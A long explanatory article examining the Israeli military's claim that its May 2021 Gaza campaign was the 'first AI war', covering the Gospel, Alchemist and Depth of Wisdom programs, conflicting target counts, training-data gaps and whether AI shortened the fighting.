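# Israel's 2021 Gaza operation and the claim of the "first AI war"

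## What did Israel's military say about AI after the May 2021 fighting?

From 10 to 21 May 2021, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) fought a campaign in the Gaza Strip that it named Operation Guardian of the Walls. Its opponents were Hamas, the Islamist movement that has controlled Gaza since 2007, and a smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Days after the ceasefire, the IDF began calling the campaign the first artificial-intelligence war. It said it had relied on machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, and named three programs: Alchemist, Gospel and Depth of Wisdom. The systems remain classified, so nearly everything the public knows about them comes from military statements, briefings and leaks.

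The fighting followed weeks of tension in East Jerusalem. *Gaza Strip* (2021), a situation report from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, cites the threatened eviction of Palestinian families there and restrictions on access to the Old City. On the evening of 10 May, Hamas fired rockets at Jerusalem. Antebi (2022), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?*, writes that this round differed from earlier ones because Hamas planned and started it without a prior build-up in Gaza itself. The two groups went on to fire about 4,300 rockets, or some 390 a day. The average in the fifty-day war of 2014 was about 90 a day, according to the Washington Institute's *A Military Assessment of the Israel-Hamas Conflict*. Israel's Iron Dome interceptors stopped about nine in ten of the rockets heading for populated areas.

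Israel replied with an intense air campaign. The IDF's *Operation Guardian of the Walls* (2021), an official summary from 14 June, reports strikes on more than 1,500 targets, including launch sites, command centres, weapons stores and many kilometres of Hamas's tunnel network under Gaza, which the IDF calls the Metro. Aircraft also hit senior commanders in their homes and brought down multi-storey buildings. No Israeli ground force manoeuvred inside Gaza, so the campaign depended on locating targets from a distance. The ceasefire took effect at 02:00 on 21 May, according to OCHA's *Escalation in the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and Israel*. By then the fighting had killed more than 240 Palestinians in Gaza and 12 people in Israel.

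### The Jerusalem Post report

The claim about AI reached the English-speaking world in late May through *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*, an article in The Jerusalem Post by its military reporter, Anna Ahronheim. Her main source was an unnamed senior officer of the Intelligence Corps. Later writers have often failed to distinguish the officer's words from the reporter's.

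The phrase "first artificial-intelligence war" is in Ahronheim's opening sentence, where she attributes it to "the Israeli military" without quotation marks. The officer's quoted remarks are a little more modest. The officer said that AI had been a key part of the fighting for the first time, and that this was "a first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF", in which new methods and technology had served as a "force multiplier", something that makes a force more effective. The officer then described a new "multidisciplinary center" that produced hundreds of targets as the fighting developed, so that the military could go on "as long as it needs to". A further quotation, about the Metro, doesn't mention AI and instead credits "years of work, out-of-the-box thinking" and the pooling of the intelligence division's efforts with those of units in the field.

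Most of what people now repeat about the systems comes from Ahronheim's paraphrase. She wrote that in the years before the fighting, the IDF had adapted civilian technology to build a single platform holding all its data on the armed groups in Gaza. Soldiers in Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, had written the algorithms behind the three programs. Gospel recommended targets to analysts in Military Intelligence's research division, who developed them and passed them to the air force. Alchemist warned troops in the field of possible attacks. She named the third program, Depth of Wisdom, but did not describe it. Unit 9900, which analyses satellite and other imagery, could automatically detect changes in the terrain and so find rocket-launching positions.

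Ahronheim also reported two larger claims about results. One was that "Big Data" had helped the IDF combine its intelligence on the Metro into a full map, including the depth of the tunnels and the thickness of their walls, which planners used to draw up the attack. The other was that AI had shortened the fighting by gathering targets so quickly. Ahronheim wrote that the military "believes" this, and she gave no supporting figure or comparison. Earlier rounds offer little support for the claim. By the Washington Institute's count, the 2008–2009 campaign lasted 22 days and the 2014 war lasted 50, but the 2012 round, years before any of these programs, ended in eight. The officer had also boasted of a supply of fresh targets that lets the army fight for as long as it likes, which is a different benefit from a shorter war, although an army might get both if faster damage brings the other side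 to terms sooner.

The article cites no one outside the military on AI. It cites the Gaza health ministry only for casualty figures and a UN official only on the sophistication of the strikes.

A second outlet, Israel National News, published an account from IDF intelligence officers that overlaps with Ahronheim's. In it, an anonymous "senior source" says the IDF had taken away Hamas's "central dimension" by mapping the underground. Ahronheim says almost the same thing, in similar words, in her own narration. The IDF probably briefed several newsrooms from the same material. If so, some of what reads as her description is close to the military's own text. The Israel National News account credits AI with finding many of the launchers that Israel destroyed, but it does not use the phrase "AI war".

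### Did the IDF itself use the phrase?

The official summary of 14 June does not mention artificial intelligence. It refers only to combining "pinpoint intelligence with sophisticated military capabilities", which could describe almost any Israeli air campaign of the past two decades. The omission is curious if the IDF thought AI was what made the operation historic, though the page is short, written for the general public, and mostly about Hamas.

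Much better evidence comes from the November 2021 issue of Mabat Malam, a Hebrew journal for intelligence veterans. It opens with an on-the-record interview with Major General Tamir Hayman, who led the Military Intelligence Directorate, which includes Unit 8200, throughout the operation and was just leaving the post. Hayman said that a large part of the success of Guardian of the Walls came from its being "the first AI war". He also said that the directorate's "target factory" had made hundreds of new targets during the fighting, which matches the unnamed officer's account.

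Hayman, the head of Israeli military intelligence, used the phrase under his own name a few months after the fighting, but he did not define it. It comes at the end of a passage on how people and machines work together. In that passage he says that machines save analysts months or years of hard technical labour and leave them free to analyse and decide. He adds that even the most advanced machine will never manage to imagine and only chooses between one and zero. On that description, "AI war" refers to how intelligence staff prepared for the war and supplied intelligence during it, which is a much narrower meaning than most readers would assume.

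### Why the IDF wanted such systems

A target bank is a list of vetted places and people that the IDF may later decide to strike. Unit 8200 had long kept one for Hamas and for Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon, with coordinates precise enough to pick out a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building. According to Elizabeth Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep refreshing it. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the proposed target before it could enter the bank. Checking continued after a target was entered. IDF intelligence had gathered information on Jomaa Tahla, Hamas's cyber chief, long before the war, and verified it again shortly before the strike that killed him on 12 May, according to The Jerusalem Post (2023),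 whose reporter had visited the target bank's headquarters.

All this took time, and in earlier Gaza campaigns the IDF had used up its list of targets. The same article gives two reasons. Aircraft hit most of the valuable targets in the first days, and the surviving commanders and weapons moved out of the hiding places that the analysts knew about. Militants revealed their positions when they came into the open to fire rockets, but finding a new command post required new intelligence, and the old methods were too slow to supply it during a short war.

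When Aviv Kochavi became chief of staff in 2019, he ordered the creation of the Targets Directorate to bring together all the units that find targets and help them find targets faster. IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* reported in March 2019 that the new directorate's centre, which Hayman opened, had been working for about a month. It was giving priority to Gaza on Kochavi's orders, according to the report, and would apply the intelligence directorate's data science and machine learning to target-finding for the first time.

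This is almost certainly the "multidisciplinary center" mentioned in the officer's briefing. It was then two years old, which fits Ahronheim's statement that the IDF had collected thousands of targets over the previous two years. May 2021 was the first time it was used in a large campaign.

AI was only part of the change in how the IDF produced targets. Before 2019 the target staff worked in many separate places and sometimes withheld information from one another. They sometimes passed targets to the air force over a special red telephone, and someone at the other end wrote them down by hand and typed them into another system. The directorate put about 200 trained targeting soldiers in one location. The Jerusalem Post's admiring 2023 account concedes that the technology would have fallen far short of its full potential without this reorganisation. Any rise in the number of targets after 2019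 therefore has at least two causes, but the IDF's publicity in 2021 focused on AI.

Sources disagree over whether the directorate solved the target shortage before the 2021 fighting. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, explains the directorate much as the IDF does, saying it was there to build up a bank of targets in advance so that the air force would not run out. But Arab News, in an article that quotes Sylvia, states that Israel ran out of targets in 2021 as well as in 2014, and that the large bank came afterwards. This contradicts the unnamed officer, whose account is more plausible on this point because the Arab News claim fits badly with the directorate's founding date and the article offers no evidence for 2021 in particular.

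Kochavi had reasons beyond the shortage. He had already introduced large-scale data mining as head of military intelligence around 2010. As chief of staff he adopted what the Washington Institute calls a "Victory Doctrine", which for Gaza meant using massed firepower faster and with more precise intelligence than before. Fighting that way uses up targets quickly. *The AI game changer*, a longer article by Ahronheim from July 2021, lists using AI to enlarge the target bank among the aims of Momentum, Kochavi's multiyear plan for the military. In November 2022 he told an intelligence conference that the IDF now produced as many targets in a month or two as it once had in a year (JNS, *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’*, 2022). After retiring, he said in an interview quoted by The Jewish Press (2024) that AI was likely to be the most radical of all technological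 revolutions, "for better or worse".

The fullest statement of the thinking came from Yossi Sariel, whom Kochavi chose in the summer of 2020 to lead Unit 8200. Sariel had written a book, *The Human-Machine Team*, during a sabbatical year at the National Defense University in Washington, and it appeared in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Its argument on targeting starts from the procedure described above, in which sensors and intercepts produce far more material than people can read, and people must both find and approve every target. *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* reproduces a passage from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that quotes Sariel's name for the problem, a "human bottleneck", which in the book covers both finding and approving targets. Sariel wrote that a team of machines and investigators could remove it. He asked readers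 to imagine 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones on each day of it. The daily figure is roughly the number of targets that the IDF says it struck in the whole of Guardian of the Walls.

Approving targets is the contentious half of that bottleneck. Software that searches imagery faster saves labour, but the officer and the lawyer still have the same job, with more files to review. To speed up approval as well, either more people must check or each check must get shorter. Nothing in the 2021 briefing suggests that the IDF had sped up approval in this way; in Ahronheim's account, Gospel recommends targets and analysts produce them. Sariel took command in February 2021, three months before the fighting, and his unit had by then been experimenting with data science for more than seven years. The operation should therefore not be read as a trial of his book, although the Washington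 Post credits him with championing Gospel.

### The motive for publicity

Intelligence services do not usually advertise their methods, but the IDF named three secret programs within days of a ceasefire, partly out of pride or salesmanship. Israeli military intelligence briefed Blaise Misztal on its AI in 2021. Misztal is vice-president for policy at the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank that promotes US-Israeli military cooperation. He told the Washington Post in 2024 that "the world's first AI war" was all the senior commanders wanted to talk about. In the newspaper's view, they had seized on the operation as a promotional opportunity.

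Misztal was recalling this more than three years later, and the newspaper wrongly dated the war to June 2021, when it had ended on 21 May. But he had no obvious reason to make the commanders sound like promoters. In the same article he defends Israel's use of the technology, arguing that finding enemy capabilities faster makes wars shorter and reduces casualties, and he recalls the briefers stressing how rigorously they checked the machine's recommendations.

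Hayman's interview suggests a more calculating reason. His interviewers, themselves retired officers, complained that Military Intelligence had lately been getting too much press. Hayman answered that some exposure was authorised, partly to help recruitment, and that the directorate also deliberately released particular facts to provoke a response it wanted, which he called a very effective method. He was talking about publicity in general, not the AI claim, but the claim would have suited that purpose. According to the Washington Institute, Israeli strategists had made clear that the severity of the campaign was meant partly to deter Hezbollah and Iran. Saying that Israel can now find new targets for as long as a war lasts could also help deter them.

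## What did Alchemist, Gospel and Depth of Wisdom do?

Only two documents from 2021 describe the technology in any detail. They are the Jerusalem Post report and the *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* from Misztal's think tank, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), which was written by retired American officers JINSA had sent to Israel. Both rely heavily on information from Israeli officers. Fuller accounts came in 2023 and 2024, when journalists were trying to explain a much larger war in Gaza, but these often leave unclear whether a feature already existed in May 2021.

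### From raw data to a strike

The first step was collecting data, which the 2021 sources cover well. The Jerusalem Post lists intercepted signals, imagery, mapping data and human informants. JINSA adds sensors on drones and F-35 fighters, and seismic monitors along the border, some underground. Over several years the IDF gathered billions of items on the armed groups' structure, infrastructure and daily routines. The Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted also mentions phone numbers, social media profiles and chat groups, but not when the IDF began to use them.

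Both 2021 documents describe a single database for intelligence on Gaza. To build it, according to JINSA, Military Intelligence set up a new cloud system with the IDF's Cyber Defense Directorate, moved data out of older systems, rewrote its classification rules and disbanded some units that were ineffective or resisted the change. The name "the pool" appears only later, in the Washington Post, which traces the pool to communication failures in the 2006 Lebanon war and credits it to Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The database JINSA describes sounds newer, but it may be the same one on new hardware. Neither account makes this clear.

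Algorithms search the database for patterns. According to JINSA, the IDF used machine learning to recognise what command posts and rocket launchers typically look like in the data. The Washington Post describes software that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket, but doesn't date the example. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in half an hour.

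Software then suggested a target, and an analyst reviewed the suggestion. The Jerusalem Post names Gospel as the program used in this step. JINSA describes the same step without naming a program, and says analysts and software worked in "man-machine teams" to build a folder on each target before the war.

There is less evidence on how the IDF vetted targets in 2021. JINSA's officers concluded that it had "robust processes" for the legal review of targets, methods of attack and likely harm to civilians, but their report doesn't describe the approval steps. The accounts of the two-source rule and the sign-off by a senior officer and a lawyer come from people who spoke to the Washington Post in 2024. They presented both requirements as long-standing practice, so these very probably applied in 2021.

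An approved target goes into the target bank, where it can stay for years. Attacking it is a separate decision. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which Noah Sylvia wrote nine months into the later war, describes how this stage generally works. Planners choose a time, an aircraft and a munition, estimate how many civilians the strike might kill, and compare the plan with the rules of engagement. A legal adviser comments and a commander approves or refuses. These steps happen much faster when a target has just appeared and may soon vanish.

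The IDF attacked both kinds of target in May 2021. According to JINSA, it had used up much of its pre-war list by the second half of the fighting, and then relied on new targets that aircraft, drones and tanks helped to find. This partly supports the Arab News claim that the target bank ran out in 2021, although in JINSA's account new targets replaced the old ones. The time between suggesting a target and attacking it must therefore have shrunk in the second week. However, JINSA also reports that surveillance aircraft often watched a site for hours before a strike to see whether civilians had left.

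### Gospel

Gospel existed before the fighting. Brumfiel (2023) notes in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that Gospel won an innovation award in 2020, and Human Rights Watch (2024) cites an article on the IDF's website from the same year about a tool that closely resembles it.

Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that Gospel is the last in a chain of programs. The others gather and classify intelligence, and Gospel then makes a recommendation to an analyst. The Washington Post similarly calls it an "umbrella system". Hundreds of algorithms feed their estimates into it, and analysts query the result. Both descriptions date from after 2021.

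Accounts differ on which targets Gospel may suggest. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports about the later war, lists only structures: tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" (civilian buildings whose destruction is meant to shock the population into pressuring Hamas). Mimran includes individual fighters.

In an earlier RUSI commentary, Sylvia questioned how much of the work Gospel did. To create a target by itself, the software would have to take in data in many formats, judge each item's relevance and reliability, merge it with existing records and produce a usable file. Sylvia thought this was far beyond anything other armies had in service. Commanders would also distrust such a system, and the cross-checking they demanded would take up part of the time it saved. Sylvia thought it more likely that the software sorted the intelligence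 and marked places for a closer look, while humans created the targets. Armies have used computers for that kind of sorting for decades.

Sylvia was responding to reports from 2023, but the argument fits the 2021 evidence fairly well. In The Jerusalem Post's account, it is the analysts who "produce quality targets". The point about technical difficulty is weaker, because if hundreds of narrow algorithms fed Gospel, as the Washington Post reports, nobody had to build one program that could do everything. In a later RUSI article, Sylvia describes analysis as a job for several specialised models, each giving a probability, and concedes that reporting on another Israeli program had challenged many assumptions. Sylvia adds that outsiders can't verify the reports without access to the systems.

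This dispute is partly about words, since some people call an "area of interest" what others call a "suggested target". The more important question is how much an analyst had to add before a suggestion became a target, and nobody has published that for 2021. The Washington Post reported that in the early days of the later war, a review took between three minutes and five hours.

In May 2021, Unit 8200 also used a fourth tool, which The Jerusalem Post's report left out. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* covers a talk at Tel Aviv University by Colonel Yoav, the head of the unit's AI centre. The tool took a list of people the IDF had already incriminated and found other "dangerous people" within seconds. Yoav said this had once taken weeks and hundreds of investigators. Israel Defense treats the tool as separate from Alchemist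 and Gospel. Human Rights Watch, apparently working from the same talk, believes it was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Lavender scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Yoav added that the unit had updated the system about 150 times during the operation. That is almost fourteen updates a day, which must have left little time to test each version.

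### Alchemist

Alchemist was a defensive warning program, and everything known about it comes from a few lines in The Jerusalem Post. It updated as the situation changed, and every unit commander in the field had it on a tablet. Since no Israeli force manoeuvred inside Gaza, most of its users must have been on the Israeli side of the border. No source explains what data it used, how precise its warnings were, or how often they were false.

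The tablet was "user-friendly", according to the report. But Ahronheim wrote two months later that the IDF's computing branch, the C4I Directorate, had sent soldiers to the Gaza Division to help commanders understand all the data they had received. She doesn't say whether the data included Alchemist's warnings.

Anti-tank fire killed Staff Sergeant Omer Tabib, the only Israeli soldier to die in the fighting, outside Netiv Ha'asara, an Israeli community beside the Gaza border. The military told The Jerusalem Post that troops had already received an alert about possible anti-tank fire at their jeeps in that area. The article mentions the alert just after describing Alchemist but doesn't say that Alchemist sent it. The military was still investigating the attack when the article appeared.

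If the alert did come from Alchemist, the software correctly warned of the attack, but a soldier still died. A warning helps only if a commander can act on it, for instance by moving vehicles behind cover, and troops who guard a border can't stay behind cover for eleven days. The more warnings they get, the harder it is to know which ones to act on. A single case also can't show how accurate the program was. That would require knowing how many warnings were followed by an attack, how many were false alarms, and how many attacks came without a warning, and none of these counts are public.

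### Depth of Wisdom and the map of the Metro

Almost nothing is public about Depth of Wisdom beyond its name. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, lists it among other programs without saying what it does. No description seems to have appeared under its Hebrew name either.

No source connects the name Depth of Wisdom with tunnels. The map of the Metro is the one large achievement that The Jerusalem Post doesn't attach to a named program, but Israel National News credits the technology behind the map to Unit 9900, whereas Depth of Wisdom came from Unit 8200.

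Unit 9900 relied on change detection, in which software compares images of the same ground from different dates and flags any differences. According to Israel National News, the unit applied AI to drone footage, photographs and readings from special sensors, and followed Hamas's digging for years. Intelligence staff used the results to make two maps of Gaza, one of the surface and one of the underground. The software looked for signs such as tiny changes on farmland, over years of satellite images, that might mean a new tunnel or a buried launcher, according to the Washington Post.

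Images taken from above can show fresh soil or a new shed, but not a tunnel itself, and both signs have innocent explanations in a place where people farm and build. The Jerusalem Post says the final map included the depth of the tunnels and the thickness of their walls. Those details must have come from other sources, perhaps informants, intercepts or seismic sensors. Analysts probably used change detection to decide where to look, then relied on other intelligence to identify what was there.

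The Jerusalem Post says that Unit 9900 found rocket launchers during the fighting, including a group of 14 next to a school. It also says that the military hit launching positions "after firing". In those cases the software didn't stop the first rocket, although destroying the launcher may have prevented further launches.

### Why these are not autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. None of the software described here fires anything. Gospel makes suggestions, Alchemist issues warnings, and Unit 9900's software marks places on images. These three are decision-support systems because a person decides what to do with their output. Depth of Wisdom is presumably one too, but that is a guess because its function is unknown.

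Mimran and three other legal scholars apply the distinction in *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. They classify only two of the Israeli systems they discuss as autonomous weapons, Iron Dome and David's Sling, which both intercept incoming missiles. In their view, Gospel is neither a weapon nor a decision-maker, because a commander may ignore it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, cites Mimran and one of those co-authors, Gal Dahan, for the claim that such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting.

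Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, might be expected to defend it, but the Lieber Institute article also says that states should put tools like Gospel through a legal review. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and says this bias is hard to avoid when fighting is intense.

Human Rights Watch questions the idea that Gospel merely advises. It argues that the program in effect sorts buildings into civilian objects and military objectives, a distinction that the laws of war require the attacker to make. Gospel is still correctly classified as an advisory tool rather than a weapon, but that classification reveals little about how careful the targeting was. If an analyst accepts Gospel's suggestions without real scrutiny, the software has made most of the decision, even if the analyst formally has the final say.

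### The missing records of rejected targets

JINSA's report is full of praise for the IDF but nonetheless identifies a gap in the data used to train its algorithms. Software that learns to recognise targets needs examples both of targets and of sites that looked suspicious but weren't targets. The IDF had plenty of examples of targets. But when analysts examined a site and decided it was not a target, the IDF did not keep the record, so its algorithms had no such examples to learn from.

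An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a city has 100,000 buildings, and 1,000 of them hold weapons. The software finds 90% of those, which gives 900 correct suggestions. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000, which adds 1,980 false ones. The analysts receive 2,880 suggestions, and fewer than a third are right. Harmless buildings are so much more numerous that even a low error rate among them swamps the correct results. The outcome is also very sensitive to that rate:

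| Harmless buildings wrongly flagged (invented) | Correct suggestions | False suggestions | Share of suggestions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

The army in this example can measure the 90% by running the software on weapons stores it already knows about and counting how many the software finds. To measure the 2%, it needs records of buildings that analysts have checked and cleared. If it has thrown those records away, it can't tell which row of the table applies. It could treat every building that isn't on its list as harmless and count how many the software flags. But then any undiscovered weapons store the software flagged would count as an error, even though the software is supposed to find those.

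A careful analyst would discard all 1,980 false suggestions before they led to strikes, though this would take a lot of time. But an army that doesn't know the error rate doesn't know how much it is relying on that analyst, or how many analysts it needs.

Engineers can train software without confirmed negatives. One method, "positive unlabeled learning", uses confirmed cases together with many unchecked ones. Human Rights Watch believes that the 2021 tool for finding people used this method and that Gospel probably does too, though it offers no direct evidence for Gospel. If Human Rights Watch is right, this fits JINSA's finding, since engineers would choose this method if they had no rejected targets on file. But to estimate the error rate, they would still have to assume how common real targets are and that the hidden ones resemble those already found. Human Rights Watch says the process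 depends heavily on guesswork when applied to a large population.

The gap also undercuts the JINSA report's description of a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms grew faster and more proficient as data flowed in. If the IDF saved only the approvals, the software received any mistaken approvals as examples of targets and had no correct rejections to offset them. A program trained this way can get faster and report higher confidence without becoming more accurate. Misztal told Brumfiel in December 2023 that he hoped the IDF had since fixed the problem.

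### Doubts inside military intelligence

Some Israeli officers also worried about the software's accuracy. The Washington Post reports that an internal audit found that some software for processing Arabic failed to interpret important slang words and phrases. Two of the newspaper's sources said the software's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's would have been. Another said that Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, or watermelon, as code for a bomb, and that the software couldn't distinguish conversations about bombs from those about fruit.

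*How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, 2022) reports that the unit's own commander believed that a machine can create information from big data better than people can, but that it doesn't understand the context. The watermelons are a good example of this.

A second complaint was that the daily intelligence reports didn't show senior commanders whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former senior official doubted that even the person who prepared the report knew the difference. This also matters for target vetting, though the newspaper doesn't discuss it. Two sources protect against error only if they are independent. Two programs that read the same intercepts may well make the same mistake, and an officer who can't see where the findings came from can't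 check whether they are independent.

Davidi argues in *Civilian Disruption, Military Intelligence*, a Hebrew article in an IDF journal, that AI tools and other borrowings from the civilian world increased Military Intelligence's output and speed but weakened responsibility and control, and blurred the line between collecting intelligence and researching it.

The Washington Post doesn't date the audit, so it may not describe the software as it was in May 2021. Some of the newspaper's sources are former commanders who attribute Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023 to enthusiasm for AI, and they may remember their doubts as clearer than they were. The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate. JINSA's finding about the rejected targets is less likely to reflect hindsight, because it dates from 2021 and most likely came from the IDF.

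## How much did AI contribute to the operation's results?

Israeli officers have given several different figures for how many targets AI helped to find in May 2021. The IDF hasn't released the records that would explain the differences, so outsiders can only compare the figures to see which are compatible.

### The target counts

The officer who briefed Ahronheim in 2021 mentioned only hundreds of new targets, found during the fighting. In October 2021, JINSA's officers put the number at several hundred "in a matter of days", mostly in the second half of the operation.

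Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 gave the first exact number, 200, in his 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University. At least three outlets covered the talk, and they describe the 200 differently. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets". Israel Defense reports a bank of 200 new targets made with the unit's AI tools. Ynetnews reports 200 targets "for elimination", which sounds like people rather than buildings.

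Yoav's account of the method also suggests that people helped shape the results. The software takes known groups, identifies their close contacts, calculates relevant features, ranks the results and applies a threshold. The number of targets therefore depends partly on where people set the threshold. Lowering it produces a longer list from the same data, with more mistakes. Yoav was also franker than most officers about how war strains the software, saying that the unit's platforms "go crazy with a lot of edge cases".

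Kochavi, who had just retired as chief of staff, gave a much larger figure in June 2023. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he says that "once this machine was activated" in Guardian of the Walls, it generated 100 new targets a day, and that the IDF attacked half of them. In the past, he says, the IDF produced 50 targets a year in Gaza. The "machine" is the Targets Directorate, which he describes as hundreds of officers and soldiers "powered by AI capabilities". The Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted repeats his numbers as a before-and-after comparison for Gospel, but as Kochavi worded it, they are the output of the whole directorate, including its people.

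According to the same investigation, the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets. The investigation cites a talk by a Unit 8200 commander at Tel Aviv University, and its two examples, a missile squad commander and an anti-tank missile unit, are the same ones Yoav gave. This is almost certainly the talk for which reporters at the time gave the figure 200.

| Figure for May 2021 | Source | Date | Compared with about 1,500 targets struck |
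|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of new targets in real time | Unnamed officer, in Ahronheim | 2021 | Too vague to calculate |
| Several hundred in a matter of days | JINSA | October 2021 | Too vague to calculate |
| 200 new targets | Colonel Yoav, in The Jerusalem Post | 2023 | 13% |
| 100 new targets a day, half of them attacked | Kochavi, in Ynetnews | June 2023 | Over 11 days: 1,100 found (73%), 550 attacked (37%) |
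| 450 targets hit with data science | Washington Post, in the NZ Herald | December 2024 | 30% |

The percentages are rough comparisons, not measured shares of the bombing. If the IDF attacked only half of Yoav's 200 new targets, those made up about 7% of the targets struck. But JINSA's officers say that analysts also used machine learning to build the target folders before the war, and a count of new targets would leave those older ones out. Software could therefore have played some part in far more than 13% of the strikes.

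Some of the numbers may be counts of different things. A target from the old bank that data science helped to locate would belong in the 450 hit but not in the 200 new ones. Kochavi doesn't say when the "machine" was activated or how long it kept up its pace. At 100 new targets a day, it would have produced Yoav's 200 in two days. At 50 attacked a day, the total would have reached the Washington Post's 450 in nine days, but then the directorate would have found 900 new targets, and Yoav's 200 would have to cover only his own unit's tools. The 450 may also be a mistake, since the newspaper puts the war in the wrong month in the same passage.

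Kochavi's daily rate is believable for a short burst. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reports that the directorate was averaging about 150 targets a day in the autumn of 2023. A full recording of Yoav's talk might settle whether he said 200 or 450. Only the IDF's logs could show where each target came from, whether an analyst changed it, and whether an aircraft attacked it.

### How much faster?

The claims about speed vary even more than the counts. Kochavi's comparison of 50 targets a year with 100 a day implies that the IDF had become 730 times faster, but his November 2022 claim of a year's targets in a month or two implies a rate only six to twelve times higher. In Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, Liran Antebi says that 200 "quality targets" took 12 days, when they had previously taken a full year, which is about 30 times faster. Yoav's version is close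 to that. Tal Mimran estimates, in an NPR report carried by WYSU (2023), that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel and its associated systems can suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is 50 to 120 times faster, though Mimran is comparing finished human work with a machine's suggestions.

Most of these comparisons set a peacetime rate against a wartime one, which exaggerates the software's contribution. During a war, drones watch Gaza constantly, many more analysts are on shift, and the other side comes out to fight. JINSA's officers list 340 attacks on rocket launch sites, 230 on launchers and 35 on mortars, about 600 in all. Many of those crews must have revealed their positions by firing, as they would have in 2014, so the IDF would have gained new targets then too. A fair comparison would use the number of new targets per day in each war, but nobody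 has published the figure for 2014.

Kochavi's baseline of 50 targets a year is also hard to reconcile with JINSA's report, according to which Israel hit about as many targets in 2014 as in 2021. At 50 a year, the IDF would have needed thirty years to collect 1,500. He was probably counting only targets that took long intelligence work, such as hidden command posts, and a baseline for those doesn't apply to a launcher just seen firing on drone footage.

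### Did AI shorten the war?

Kochavi told Ynetnews that a senior general had once said to him, "Enough already, artificial intelligence doesn't win wars." After Guardian of the Walls, Kochavi asked the general, "So, what were you saying?" Kochavi evidently thought the operation had settled the argument.

The argument that AI shortened the war rests on a comparison with 2014, when the fighting lasted 50 days instead of 11. JINSA's officers argue that Israel hit at least as many targets in the shorter time and so reached its military objectives sooner. The count for 2014 looks doubtful because the UN's commission of inquiry into that war reported more than 6,000 Israeli airstrikes, although one target may take several strikes. Even if JINSA is right about the tempo, its report attributes the short war mostly to doctrine. The plan under Momentum was to hit Hamas very hard from the start. The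 IDF opened with a large number of strikes on preselected fixed targets, then raised the intensity over the first five days. Its planners wanted to finish before foreign pressure for a ceasefire mounted. AI helped fill the target list that such a plan needs, but people decided to use up the list quickly.

Israel also had less reason to send in ground troops. In 2014, Hamas had used tunnels under the border to attack Israeli communities and troops, but by 2021 Israel had neutralised that threat. Iron Dome had also improved. By JINSA's count, it intercepted roughly 1,600 of the 1,750 projectiles heading for populated areas. The report cites one Israeli estimate that Iron Dome would have been only 50% effective without the improvements since 2014. About 875 projectiles would then have got through instead of about 150, and the government would have faced much stronger demands for an invasion.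 JINSA attributes some of the improvement to AI and to real-time data from aircraft. If AI did shorten the war, its use in air defence may have mattered as much as its use in finding targets, although the IDF's publicity was about targets.

The rocket fire is the best evidence against the idea that faster targeting forced Hamas to stop. Hamas and Islamic Jihad fired about as many projectiles in 11 days as they had in 50 in 2014, and they were still firing at the end. JINSA's own officers conclude that Israel failed to destroy all the rocket stocks and launchers. Egypt then brokered a ceasefire that left Hamas in control of Gaza and able to rearm. Hamas could stop then because its aims, in JINSA's reading, were mainly political, and it could claim to have defended Jerusalem.

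AI may still have helped shorten the war. Hamas may have found a ceasefire more attractive after losing commanders and suffering heavy damage to its tunnels. But the two wars differed in too many ways for a comparison of their lengths to show how much AI contributed.

### The damage to the Metro

The IDF's briefers linked the map of Hamas's tunnels more directly to a military result than any other achievement. *Israel destroyed 100 km of Hamas tunnels and killed 25 top operatives* (Shoval, 2021) reports that IDF spokesman Hidai Zilberman claimed on the day of the ceasefire that the strikes had destroyed 100 km of tunnels. JINSA later put the whole network at 220 miles (about 350 km), so the tunnels claimed destroyed would be a little over a quarter of it.

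In The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas's Sinwar*, Yahya Sinwar, then the leader of Hamas in Gaza, claims that Hamas had more than 500 km of tunnels, that the strikes had affected less than 5% of them, and that repairs would take a few days. On his figures, Israel had damaged about 25 km, a quarter of what Zilberman claimed. Both men had obvious reasons to distort the numbers. Jacob Davies, an RAF pilot who studied the operation for King's College London later that year, thought the tunnel strikes might be a breakthrough but that it was too soon to assess them. He also warned readers to be cautious about Israeli reports of success.

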